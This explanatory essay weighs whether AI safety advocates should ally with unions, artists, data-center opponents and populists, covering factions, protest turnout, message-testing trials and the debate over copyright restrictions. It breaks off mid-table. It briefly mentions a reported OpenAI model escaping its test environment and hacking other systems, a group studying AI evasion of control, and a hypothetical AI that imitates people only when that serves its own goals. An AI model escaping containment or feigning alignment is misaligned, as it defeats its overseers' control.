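# Should AI safety advocates ally with people who oppose AI for other reasons?

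## Who are the critics of AI, and what does allying with them mean?

AI safety advocates are people and organizations whose main concern is that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or because humans lose control of it. They are a small group, and many more people object to AI for other reasons. These people fear for their jobs, think AI companies copied their work, don't want a data center next door, or distrust the few firms that own the technology. Here, "non-safety critics" refers to this larger group, though hardly any of its members would use the term and they often disagree with each other. The two groups have begun to work together, mainly in the United States, but safety advocates disagree about whether they should.

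### What safety advocates fear and ask for

Andy Masley, a blogger who writes about data centers and also worries about advanced AI, listed the dangers in a 2026 post. People could use powerful AI maliciously. Society could come to depend on automated processes that nobody can follow. A small group could use AI to lock in a totalitarian world government. Or AI systems could develop goals of their own and override ours, perhaps killing everyone. Masley does not claim to know how likely any of these is, and notes that smart people disagree about the underlying facts. The usual term for the worst outcomes is existential risk, which means human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Most people who complain about AI have other concerns in mind. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential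 risk last among possible concerns, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026).

Safety advocates seek policies that range from mild to drastic. Many want developers to test frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) for dangerous abilities before release and to report serious incidents to the government. Some want limits on the computing power that companies may use to train a model. Others want a pause in development or an international treaty. The best-known request for a pause came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a safety nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter drew more than 30,000 signatures.

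For most of their history, safety advocates pursued such aims by taking jobs at AI companies, in government and at think tanks, as Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* recounts. They got some results that way, including testing and transparency requirements in the European Union's AI Act. This work needed little public support, so the question of allies became pressing only when some advocates set out to build a mass movement.

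### The other critics

AI ethics is a research and advocacy tradition concerned with present harms of AI, such as discrimination, surveillance and exploited labor. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, trace much of the quarrel between this tradition and the safety camp to a factual disagreement. Safety advocates generally think that continued progress will eventually make it possible to build autonomous systems that nobody can control. Ethics researchers generally think the chance of that is negligible for the foreseeable future, so they would rather spend money and attention on people AI already hurts. They want corporate accountability, enforced by law. The AI Now Institute, a research group in this tradition, complains in *Fight Federal Preemption to Preserve Local and State Authority over AI Regulation* that AI expands the power of "bosses, landlords,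 and corporations" over workers and tenants. It wants states and cities to stay free to regulate AI, so it opposes preemption, a federal law or order that stops states from making or enforcing their own AI laws.

Artists and rights holders have a narrower complaint, that AI companies trained their models on books, images, scripts and performances without asking or paying. They want consent and compensation. Kate Gage, who directs the Higher Ground Institute and maintains a guide to AI politics, describes the campaign by the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Writers Guild of America over training data as a separate war from the rest of labor's (Gage, in *The AI Factions*, an edition from before the 2026 midterms).

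Unions generally object that employers use AI to replace or weaken workers, and they want a say in how that happens. Beyond that, they split by trade. The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) objects that administrators sign multimillion-dollar contracts with AI firms without consulting faculty, and it has joined the nurses' union in backing a federal ban on new data centers. Construction unions want to build those data centers. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) describes blue-collar and white-collar workers as increasingly on opposite sides. A month after that article appeared, some unions formed a joint group with AI companies to work with governments on data center standards (Nichols, 2026, *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight*). The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, has not brought its members to one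 position.

The neo-Luddites, whose views are close to those of the unions, oppose technologies that they think harm workers or communities. The name comes from English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. Some people use it with pride, while others reject it as an insult. Neo-Luddites typically demand that the people who must live with a technology have the right to refuse it.

Environmental and local opponents object to data centers, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models. They complain of higher electricity bills, water use and lost land, and they ask for a moratorium, a temporary ban on building new ones. When the environmental group Food & Water Watch first called for a national moratorium in October 2025, others mostly dismissed the idea out of hand, its policy director told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). By December the group had gathered more than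 230 progressive organizations behind a letter to Congress, and days later Senator Bernie Sanders became the first national politician to take up the demand, according to Mother Jones (2026). New York has since become the first state to impose a moratorium, for one year, as Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) reported. Little of this opposition comes from fear of superintelligence. Masley points to a poll in which people explained in their own words why they opposed data centers, and very few mentioned a concern that a safety advocate would recognize as their own.

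Child-safety groups want companies held responsible for what chatbots and other products do to minors. Fairplay, Encode and Design It For Us want age checks and a legal duty of care toward young users. Civil-liberties groups that also want accountability, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, oppose age checks, which they call an ID checkpoint on the internet. The demand for accountability also has support on the right. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, endorsed a bill that would have barred minors from using AI chatbots without a parent's consent. It passed the state Senate but died in the House.

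The remaining critics are populists, who object to who owns AI. On the left, Sanders has warned against letting "a handful of billionaire Big Tech oligarchs" decide the future of the economy and of humanity (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). On the right, *How AI Is Splitting the Right* (Nicastro, 2026) describes a camp of skeptics, many religious or populist, who fear for American workers, families and local communities, and worry about the concentration of power in a tiny elite. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri is the most prominent. Nicastro finds their proposals sometimes vague, especially on jobs, where the obvious remedies make Republicans uncomfortable. Their concrete proposals tend to be limits on children's access to chatbots and on data center construction.

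Sanders is hard to place in any such grouping because he is a populist who has adopted the safety argument. His bill would halt the construction of large AI data centers until Congress passes laws that protect workers, the environment and electricity customers, and that also stop companies from releasing products that threaten "the future of humanity". He talks about loss of human control in terms that a safety advocate could endorse.

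### A map with six factions

Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, updated just after the November midterms, divides American AI politics into six. Three of them spent money on the elections through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums independently of candidates:

- **The Tech Right** wants light regulation and a single federal law that overrides the states. Venture capitalists and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, fund it.
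- **AI Safety** wants binding rules for the frontier companies. Its largest funder is itself one of those companies, Anthropic, which gave $40 million to the nonprofit Public First Action.
- **AI Populists** want to make the industry's money politically toxic. Technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors fund them, and all ten candidates they targeted in the general election lost.

The other three are AI Ethics, which has influence but doesn't spend money on elections; MAGA Populists, who matter as voters and candidates; and Pragmatists, who work on the text of bills.

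Gage's most useful distinction is between the AI Populists and AI Safety. A widely used tracker of campaign spending labels both "pro-safety", and their committees together spent $44.4 million. But Gage describes the populist groups as believing that the problem is control of AI, not the technology. Anyone who counts all that money as support for preventing catastrophe will overestimate that support.

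Gage also shows that different camps use the same words to mean different things. "Safety" means preventing extinction to safety advocates, preventing bias and discrimination to ethics researchers, and protecting children to the MAGA right. The Tech Right sees it as a cover for regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the industry it is supposed to restrain. Safety advocates use "accountability" to mean testing models, while populists use it to mean antitrust cases and subpoenas.

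The map simplifies in ways that matter for alliances. Artists, environmentalists and child-safety groups have no faction, although they include some of the most active critics. Unions appear on several sides. The AI Safety faction includes both people who want to shut down frontier development and people who regard Anthropic as the best hope of doing it carefully. Some organizations don't fit where the map places them. Gage lists the Alliance for a Better Future as an ally of the Tech Right, while Nicastro calls it socially conservative and quotes one of its advisers to explain what AI skeptics on the right believe.

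Others divide the field differently. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* describes three groups. Bristow and colleagues distrust camps altogether and prefer to compare people's views on many separate questions, such as whether AI will soon do most economically useful work, or whether the concentration of power in AI companies is undemocratic. This is probably the better approach for someone looking for allies, because two people can agree on the second question, disagree completely on the first, and still want a senator to vote the same way.

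### Four degrees of alliance

"Alliance" can mean anything from appearing on camera with a politician to funding that politician's cause, and treating these as one decision causes a lot of confusion.

In the loosest kind of alliance, a safety advocate and a critic publicly agree on a conclusion without committing to each other's programs. For example, Jeffrey Ladish appeared with Sanders in a viral video about the threat of superhuman AI. Ladish is a former Anthropic security engineer who now runs Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies how AI can evade human control.

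A campaign on a single bill takes more work but not much more commitment. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a preemption clause from a large budget bill. Gage credits a coalition that ran from Sanders and Elizabeth Warren on the left to Hawley and the broadcaster Steve Bannon on the right. Safety groups campaigned on the same side. These opponents didn't have to agree on their reasons, because a parent who wanted to save a state's chatbot law and a researcher who wanted to save a state's frontier AI law needed the same amendment. When supporters of preemption tried again through a defense bill, each group could decide again whether to join the campaign against it.

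Joint statements and standing coalitions last longer and cover more issues. The leading example that includes safety advocates is the Future of Life Institute's Pro-Human AI Declaration. According to Attack of the Fanboy, it came out of a January 2026 meeting in New Orleans of about 90 activists, union representatives, religious leaders and conservative commentators. One of its headings is accountability for AI companies, the kind of phrase that Gage finds different camps use to mean different things. Non-safety critics also form coalitions among themselves. Our Revolution, the political group that grew out of Sanders's 2016 campaign, belongs to a National Coalition to Stop Data Centers with environmental, Latino and media-justice organizations, and it names no AI safety group among the members. PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development, accepts people with other worries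 about AI on the stricter condition that they accept the group's own solutions.

The deepest commitment is to campaign for the ally's policy. Humans First comes closest to this. Staff of the Center for AI Safety, a research and policy nonprofit, incorporated it in January 2026, and the center incubated it and lent it money, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*. Transformer's main funder has also given the center more than $10 million. The plan was a nonpartisan grassroots movement for AI safety, with a left and a right wing. By April it had become a purely conservative organization under Amy Kremer, a founder of the Tea Party movement, and it then turned to data centers. In June, Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers* (2026) reported that it had rallies planned in at least 13 places. The Daily Signal's *Data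 Center Opponents Stage 142 Protests Across 42 States* (2026) put the final count for July at 142 protests. Kremer argues for AI safety to members of Congress, but at the New Jersey protest that Transformer's reporter attended, the people holding signs wanted to stop a local data center, and most knew little about Humans First beyond its name.

Safety advocates disagree mostly about standing coalitions and campaigns for an ally's policy, because these commit their name, money and time to aims they did not choose. They seldom argue over shared videos or the 99-to-1 vote. Anton Leicht, a researcher who writes on AI politics, argued in 2025 that AI safety is a poor fit for a broad coalition and that other people's "untractable or misguided proposals" would muddy the policy debate. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who moved to AI safety work, predicted that passionate people who understand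 the problem poorly would overwhelm an alliance with general opponents of AI, and gave data center water use as an example. Masley is willing to treat data center opponents as potential allies but won't repeat their claims about water and power, many of which he thinks are false.

Cathy Rogers, who studies protest movements at Social Change Lab, is more hopeful about the public and thinks many policy experts underrate it. But she says the climate movement's varied groups stay united because they all want to slow and reverse warming. She is not sure the people worried about AI could agree on any such goal.

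## Why would safety advocates want these allies?

For years, most people in AI safety had little use for allies who wanted to slow AI down, because they assumed that nobody could. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, challenged that assumption in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She had noticed that people around her would spend a decade trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, yet thought it delusional to try to get a lot of people not to build a dangerous one. She argued that people's first guess should be that slowing down was probably right, and that they should think for a while before ruling it out.

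Grace uses "slowing down" to include cutting funding for AI in general, moving people from riskier research to safer research, and halting some kinds of system until researchers are confident they are safe. She thinks this sort of restraint is ordinary. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Hardly anyone tries to clone humans, and countries came to avoid it without explicitly coordinating. Valuable technologies can also go undeveloped when nobody opposes them. Alexander Fleming noticed what mold did to bacteria in 1928, but no one seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. These examples show that commercial pressure is weaker than people often assume, though none of the investment in cloning or mold was ever close to today's investment in AI.

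The case for allies follows from what Grace says about coordination. A norm can hold without a treaty, and even without much agreement on the reasons for it, though people tend to picture coordination as a treaty that every country signs and is tempted to break. Her example is political correctness, which she thinks could persist with few true believers because everyone else fears disapproval. If people broadly condemned AI progress, she expects the effects to reach job choices, lab policies and national laws. This might answer a standard objection to slowing down, that advocates would first have to convince a huge number of people that AI might kill them. For example, an engineer who isn't convinced of that might still turn down a job at an AI company because of what it did to illustrators.

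Grace also suspects some of the resistance is social. Safety advocates have friends at AI companies, and people who admire what technology has done for humanity can find it painful to be "superficially on the side of Luddism". The embarrassment has no strategic value, but the friendships may, because they help safety advocates get a hearing inside the companies.

### The same few companies

Gideon Futerman, who came to AI from the politics of solar geoengineering, argued directly for a coalition in 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4. His argument tries to avoid the factual dispute between the safety and ethics camps. If AI systems are only "stochastic parrots", as some critics call them, which string words together without understanding, then companies are putting unreliable systems in charge of things that matter, and their talk of superintelligence draws attention away from the people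 they hurt. If superintelligence is close, the same companies are risking everyone's lives. In both cases a handful of firms make decisions for the rest of the world with almost no oversight. Futerman concludes that both camps should want to slow or halt the research, reduce the hype, and get governments and the public to look much harder at whether anyone should build these systems.

Futerman thinks each camp has strengths the other lacks. Ethics researchers have been better at countering hype, while safety advocates may even have sped up AI development. Safety advocates bring urgency and an interest in stopping problems at the research stage, before a product reaches anyone. He also credits coalitions smaller and poorer than an AI coalition would be with delaying solar geoengineering for at least a decade, and says similar ones have constrained genetically modified crops and nuclear energy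 in parts of the world.

This works best for someone who wants a halt. If the companies stopped developing AI and people stopped deploying it, the harms that worry each camp would stop too. It works less well for milder remedies, because two harms can come from the same firm and still need different rules. A court could order an AI company to pay every author whose books it copied, and the company could write the checks and go on to train a more dangerous model. (The AI researcher Matthew Barnett goes further and objects that some allies' restrictions could make AI less safe.)

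Futerman considers the objection that governments should regulate the release of AI systems and leave research alone. He answers, first, that research brings companies money and influence, which make a dangerous release harder to prevent, and second, that a sufficiently powerful system is a threat before anyone releases it. An ethics researcher could accept the first point. The second, which is many safety advocates' main reason for restricting research at all, will not persuade anyone who thinks such a system is far off.

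### Numbers against money

In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, John Sherman and Alex McCoy, head of the left coalition at Humans First, argue for these alliances on grounds of political power. McCoy assumes Congress will legislate on AI and expects the law to reflect whichever organized constituencies get involved. The industry is already involved through Leading the Future, a network of pro-AI super PACs that has reported raising more than $75 million and claims to have raised $140 million. By contrast, *AI in on the march* (Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel, 2025) puts the share of global AI funding that goes to civic safety initiatives at less than 0.1 percent. McCoy argues that safety advocates can never outmatch the industry's money and influence by persuasion alone, so they have to ally with constituencies that have their own power.

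He expects the protests that matter to be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centers. He thinks these problems all stem from a group of billionaire investors and executives who answer to nobody, and that people who fear extinction are worried about the same underlying problem. McCoy's own position also shows how hard the plan is to carry out, since Humans First lost its left wing.

Sherman, a former television and video producer, runs the AI Risk Network. Extinction is his main concern, but he believes safety advocates will have to take "side roads" to reach a public that worries about other things. The article describes an imaginary family in Ohio. The father is uneasy about AI at his office, a data center is going up behind the school, nobody knows what the teenager is doing on ChatGPT, and the eldest wants to leave college to work in construction. Sherman wants advocates to seek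 out all of these people and make unsafe AI bad for business. When colleagues object, he asks them how well their own approach is working.

Anton Leicht objects that a movement taking on every issue will drop extinction risk. McCoy replies that if safety advocates stay out of politics, Congress will leave their concerns out anyway. Transformer adds that organized politics gives frightened people an alternative to violence. Its article appeared soon after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Climate campaigners have warned of catastrophe for decades without prompting many attacks on oil executives, which gives the idea some support, though only by analogy.

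*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 essay by a technology founder new to the field, offers a reason to think McCoy and Sherman are right that numbers can beat money. It argues that money works best on technical questions that few voters follow, and cites a well-known study of nearly 1,800 American policy questions, which found that average citizens' wishes had almost no independent effect on government policy. But once an issue starts to decide elections, a donation is worth less to a politician whose constituents are angry. The Senate's 99-to-1 vote against preemption fits this account. The founder admits that gun control is a counterexample, because enormous and sustained public pressure has produced very little from Congress.

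The same essay makes the best argument that an ally's narrow campaign can lead to something a safety advocate wants. In Britain, a father went public about the harmful content that Instagram had shown his daughter, Molly Russell, before her death. The campaign that followed helped produce the Online Safety Act, which gave a regulator broad powers over platforms. The government has since extended the act to AI chatbots. By analogy, the testing, incident reporting and independent oversight that parents demand for chatbots could later apply to catastrophic risks. The founder calls this overlap the essay's least proven claim, and it does look weak in places, because a regulator who can check whether a chatbot encourages self-harm may not know how to check whether a model can escape its developer's control.

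### What moves people to act

Safety advocates need allies partly because fear of extinction alone doesn't bring many people out to protest. A poll covered in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) found this fear in almost two thirds of Americans, but few act on it. Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, notes that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but that the issue "isn't yet extremely important to them".

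The Seismic Foundation's 2025 poll of more than 10,000 people in five countries found that existential risk ranked last among their concerns about AI. According to Transformer, this held in every demographic group. The top concern, shared by 60 percent, was that AI would replace human relationships, and job loss came second. Seismic also found that concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67 to 36 percent in two years, even as safety advocates talked about it more. These findings seem hard to reconcile with the 63 percent in the later American poll. But the polls surveyed different people at different times, and someone can believe that AI might end humanity while worrying more about their job.

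Polls on how worried people are about AI give little indication of who will act. Social Change Lab, the British research group where Cathy Rogers works, calls the difference between worry and action a "mobilization gap" and set out to measure it. Its funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, describes a study in which researchers randomly divide a representative sample into groups and present each with a different harm, such as job losses, AI warfare, surveillance or extinction. They then record what people say they would do, and whether they sign a petition or join a campaign group when offered the chance.

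The resulting trial, from March 2026, had 3,467 British adults, and the lab registered its plans in advance. Participants spent time reading about a harm, and the researchers then scored their willingness to act on it. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* gives these scores:

| Harm | Willingness to act (index) |
|---|---|
| Environmental damage | 100 |
| Job loss | 58 |
| Damage to relationships | 38 |
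| Human extinction | 14 |

Extinction scored lowest of the harms in the trial, at 14. The top score was exactly 100, which suggests that the lab scaled its index to the highest-scoring harm, so the 14 probably does not mean that 14 percent of people would act. By the end, over a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. People were also more willing to act on harms that are happening now and on harms to others, especially people they feel responsible for. The threat from a possible future superintelligence fits neither description well.

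*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach et al., 2025) offers a psychological explanation. People push away thoughts of their own death. They also find exponential change hard to picture, so a warning that AI could go from useful to uncontrollable within months sounds implausible. And a story in which everyone dies has nobody to rescue and gives the listener nothing to do. In the paper's message test, with 1,063 people, risks to jobs and to children had the most potential to mobilize people, and existential risk again had the least. The paper isn't fully independent of the Seismic poll, since CFG's summary lists Seismic as a co-author.

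The two experiments had similar results for the weakest messages but not for the strongest. Job loss was one of the strongest messages in one experiment, but in the other it scored little more than half as high as the environmental message. This evidence therefore doesn't clearly show whether a safety group should choose unions or environmentalists as allies.

A bigger limitation is that people who will act against one harm may not act against another. Suppose a woman in Leeds reads about the water that data centers use and decides to write to her member of Parliament. She may not care whether the government tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, or may never have heard of these models. The petition is a slightly better sign because it asked for AI regulation in general, but "regulation" is vague enough that each signer could have had a different law in mind.

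The trial has other limits. Signing a petition during a survey takes seconds, and Social Change Lab warned in its Manifund proposal that messages that work in controlled settings may not mobilize anyone outside them. The participants were British, while most of the alliances are American. The news can also shift the results. Researchers noticed that anger about child safety surged during the peak week of the scandal over people using the chatbot Grok to make fake nude images.

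Some evidence suggests that a campaigner can lead people from one worry to another. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups from July and August in which liberal and conservative men and women reacted to messages about AI risk. One narrative worked with all of them. It began with present problems such as jobs, data centers and harm to children, moved on to an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked other systems, and ended with future catastrophe. Focus groups are small, and a favorable reaction to a message is even weaker evidence that someone will march than a signature is. But this is the closest anyone has come to testing the "side roads" that Sherman wants to take.

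These experiments all tested messages, not alliances. A safety group that learns that people care about jobs can start talking about jobs without allying with a union. The case for a coalition also depends on McCoy's claim that unions and other groups have members, money and access that safety advocates cannot build for themselves in time. That claim is plausible, but it doesn't come from the trial.

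Warnings about extinction also persuade politicians more than they persuade the public. ControlAI, a British campaign group with a team of three, used them to get more than a hundred parliamentarians of different parties to publicly support AI safety measures. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* compares the group's recruitment with that of eight other British campaigns and credits it with two debates in the House of Lords and a cross-party amendment in the Commons. It rates more funding for this work among the most cost-effective options for people who take extinction from AI seriously. However, politicians give up little by lending their names, and Britain's promised AI bill had still stalled.

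### Who turns up

Protests about extinction risk from AI have mostly stayed small since June 2025, when Social Change Lab's essay in Waging Nonviolence called acts of resistance to AI "disparate and localized". PauseAI, the largest international group that campaigns on extinction risk, drew about 300 people in London in February 2026, its biggest protest up to then. A month later, Stop the AI Race drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people in San Francisco. Hundreds marched past the city's AI offices in July (Hunter, 2026, *Photos*), but a September rally outside a technology conference drew only about two dozen (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*).

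Opponents of data centers are much better at mobilizing people. In one small Pennsylvania town, a petition with more than 1,800 signatures stopped a proposed data center. Signing a petition is easier than marching, so comparing signatures with march turnout overstates their advantage. But by mid-2026, more than 800 community groups in 49 states were organizing against data centers, and safety advocates have nothing comparable.

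The most recent protests give some reason to doubt that a broader set of causes draws a larger crowd. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reports that PauseAI drew around 1,000 people to a rally on November 21, 2026, more than three times its February crowd. Two weeks later, the climate group Extinction Rebellion and a newer group, Pull The Plug, drew hundreds to a March Against the Machines in London. Pull The Plug's invitation, *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, listed copyright theft, misinformation, surveillance, data centers and environmental damage, but not extinction, and offered separate blocs for climate activists, trade unionists and students. Two protests prove little, but the one with the long list of grievances drew a smaller crowd than the one about advanced AI. People may turn out against data centers because one is being built near them,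 and a safety group doesn't gain that advantage by listing more causes.

The broadest American attempt so far was a national walkout on October 20. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists Stop the AI Race as a partner alongside National Nurses United, the Sunrise Movement, Women's March and Food & Water Watch. It also quotes someone who puts the chance that AI could kill all humans above 10 percent. KQED's *'Freeze AI Now:' Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) reported that protesters at the San Francisco rally called for a freeze on rapid AI development and more thoughtful regulation from Congress. The walkout was much closer to what McCoy has in mind than the London march was, because nurses and climate campaigners endorsed a demand that Stop the AI Race would have made without them.

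## Can an ally's restrictions on AI make it less safe?

In December 2022, digital artists staged a mass protest against AI-generated images on ArtStation, a portfolio site. A few people were also trying to hire a lobbyist to push for stricter copyright law. Some of Matthew Barnett's friends thought people worried about AI catastrophe should join these efforts, because any obstacle to AI would buy time. Barnett warned in *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites* (2022) that such alliances could make AI harder to control.

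He didn't mind a safety advocate telling an artist "I agree with delaying AI, but not for that reason", and he sympathized with much of Grace's case for slowing down. He objected to pushing for the artists' own policies on the theory that they were better than nothing. He thought this might be mildly dishonest, but he worried mainly about the consequences.

### Barnett's argument

Barnett points out that AI progress depends on several inputs, chiefly computing power, data and better algorithms. If a law blocks one of them, companies will carry on with the others. For example, a company that loses access to most books and images can still buy more chips. The law therefore affects what kind of AI the company builds as well as how soon. Barnett thinks some kinds are easier than others to align with what people intend, so it matters a great deal which input a law restricts.

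He wants regulators to use differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones rather than slowing everything. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, gives the example of renewable energy. Governments and investors paid to develop it long before it could compete with coal, because they could see what burning coal was doing to the climate. But artists and their lobbyists aren't offering to speed up protective technologies. They can only help slow things down, so a safety advocate who joins them has to hope that their restrictions slow the dangerous technologies.

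Barnett expects the restrictions artists want to help with safety only by coincidence, because artists choose them to protect their income and their control over their work. This seems too pessimistic, since artists and safety advocates want to restrict the same companies, and a law that costs those companies money may slow them down whatever its purpose.

Barnett's next premise is that poor rules may be hard to replace. Temporary measures sometimes become permanent. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on its oldest nuclear plants, and within months it decided to close all of its plants. But biologists who agreed to suspend some genetic engineering experiments in 1974 resumed them under safety guidelines within a few years. Barnett doesn't say which case a copyright law would resemble. Even a failed campaign might do damage. In *Press Play To Continue*,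 Leicht expects pauses and moratoria to fail politically and leave AI politics worse than before.

Barnett also mentions overhang, though it isn't his main reason. An overhang builds up when a restriction holds back one input while the others improve. Suppose the government caps the size of training runs and repeals the cap four years later. By then chips have improved, and companies can afford runs ten times larger than the cap allowed. They might make the whole jump at once, and safety researchers would never study the models in between. The same could happen with data if a court struck down a copyright rule after companies had spent years improving everything else. The jump would be smaller if the restriction had also discouraged companies from buying chips.

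### Models trained on old books

Barnett's main example is a copyright law so strict that companies can train commercial models only on very permissively licensed data, such as public domain works. American copyright can last 95 years, so he suggests that using such a model might feel like talking to someone from more than 95 years ago.

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe building a language model like this. It has 13 billion parameters, and they trained it only on text from before 1931. Willison (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, notes that the base version's training data is all out of copyright in the United States. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, the model's answers describe a second world war as unlikely and 2026 as a world of steamships, railroads and penny novels.

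But a copyright law wouldn't have to limit models to old text, because plenty of modern text is openly licensed. For *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), researchers gathered eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources and trained two 7-billion-parameter models on it. These performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which were trained with similar amounts of computing power but on unlicensed text. All these models are small by current standards, so the result doesn't show how much performance a frontier company would lose.

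A later comparison, *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025), found that two of the three permissively licensed datasets gave worse results than every curated dataset with mixed or unspecified licenses, at every scale tested. The third, MixtureVitae, nearly matched the popular dataset FineWeb-Edu on average, but almost entirely because of two of the eleven tests. On the other nine, FineWeb-Edu led 0.64 to 0.59. The researchers concluded that licensing alone does not predict how well a model performs, since the mix and filtering of the text matter too. A strict copyright law would probably make models somewhat worse, but not make their writing sound as if it came from 1930.

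It also isn't what most artists were asking for. A commenter on Barnett's post, c.trout, had heard visual artists demand consent or payment, and had never heard anyone call for a ban on collecting ordinary text from the internet. (Later court rulings and settlements have turned on much the same demands.)

Barnett's more serious worry is about safety research. Organizations can generally get the data they need for alignment now, unless it is private, but a strict law could change that. Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, supported him in the comments. Pope thinks the best hopes for alignment begin with training models to imitate people, because this is the main way current models pick up human values. If companies could train models on data from only a narrow range of people, he expects the imitation would be less robust and miss subtler parts of what people care about. He also thinks this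 might be unfair to everyone whose writing the companies had to leave out.

Jaime Sevilla, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, disagreed about the data. He thought the most useful data for alignment was probably not public. It would be things like scores and direct feedback on a model's answers, which companies collect themselves and a copyright law would hardly affect. Licensing might even help some researchers. *The Common Pile v0.1* notes that scientists use public training datasets to study how models learn and what they memorize, but that developers who train on unlicensed text often can't share it. Rights holders have already forced one such dataset, the Pile, offline.

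### The replies

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, replied that he didn't know of anyone who wanted to adopt the neo-Luddites' agenda, and that working with them for specific purposes was a different matter. His objection was fair in 2022, when the only examples Barnett could cite were his friends. It is less fair now that Humans First, which began as an AI safety movement, has organized protests against data centers across the country.

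Casper also argued that a law that hinders alignment research makes AI less safe only if it hinders risky research less. Suppose very powerful AI is ten years away and safety researchers need twelve years to learn how to control it. A law that delays the AI by three years and the safety research by one would close the gap. If it instead delays the AI by one year and the safety research by three, the gap grows from two years to four, even though AI progress has slowed. Casper asked for a concrete story in which a copyright law widens the gap, which Barnett's post doesn't contain.

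Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment, came closest to supplying it. She imagines three thresholds, each an amount of data and computing power. At the reckless threshold, a developer who had all the right algorithms could build very powerful AI without any attempt at alignment. The aligned threshold is higher, because safeguards have costs. The brute-force threshold is what a developer would need to get there with something like the methods of 2022, and Kosoy guesses that it is higher still. She expects AI built by brute force to be unaligned, even if its developers were training it to imitate people, because it might imitate them only when that served its own goals. The effect of a restriction then depends on where the limit falls:

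| Limit on data and computing power | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Above the brute-force threshold | Developers can build unaligned AI with familiar methods |
| Between the aligned and brute-force thresholds | Brute force fails, but aligned AI is still possible |
| Between the reckless and aligned thresholds | Very powerful AI is possible, but aligned AI is not |
| Below the reckless threshold | Nobody can build very powerful AI, which buys time |

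If the limit starts in the bottom row and the government relaxes it gradually, developers will pass through the row above, where only unaligned AI is possible. Kosoy thought most restrictions on data and computing power might well do more good than harm, but called her overall conclusion uncertain. Her model shows how a restriction could be worse than either a looser or a tighter one, but nobody knows where the thresholds are, so a senator can't use it to decide how to vote.

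Lauro Langosco thought Barnett was giving too much weight to effects of this kind. He argued that the main effect of any strong restriction on training data is clearly to slow AI down, while the effects on alignment are more speculative and probably weaker. He agreed that it might be bad to stop companies from fine-tuning their models on user data, but he didn't expect artists to lobby for that. He also thought a successful alliance would look for and push policies that both sides wanted.

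David Manheim, who works on AI policy, complained that the post was too abstract to guide anyone's decisions and that it encouraged people to condemn collaboration without helping them tell good collaboration from bad. Barnett admitted that he had been a bit vague, but said that he wouldn't endorse funding the artists' lobbying effort, for example. Manheim agreed that donating to the Concept Art Association was not effective. Barnett said he wasn't asking anyone to refuse to work with neo-Luddites, and he changed the title back to "Slightly against" to reflect his mixed feelings.

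Another commenter, Dzoldzaya, disputed the claim that "we can choose" which regulations are adopted, arguing that safety advocates almost certainly can't. With luck they will take part in negotiations where everyone else wants something different, so they should support any proposal that is better than nothing, after allowing for the risk of being stuck with it. I think this is right about how laws get made, but it doesn't fully answer Barnett, because safety groups can still choose how to spend their own money. Artists will lobby for copyright rules with or without them, so a safety group might do more good by getting one harmful clause removed than by adding its name to the campaign.

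### Three restrictions compared

Sevilla suggested judging the artists' demands one at a time, and his approach works for other restrictions too. Suppose Congress is considering three bills. One caps the computing power a company may use to train a model. Another allows companies to train only on works whose owners have opted in. The third requires labels on anything AI produces.

| Bill | Effect on capabilities | Effect on safety research |
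|---|---|---|
| Cap on computing power | Probably large | Small for most projects |
| Opt-in training data | Moderate and uncertain | Could help or harm |
| Labels on AI output | Very small | Very small |

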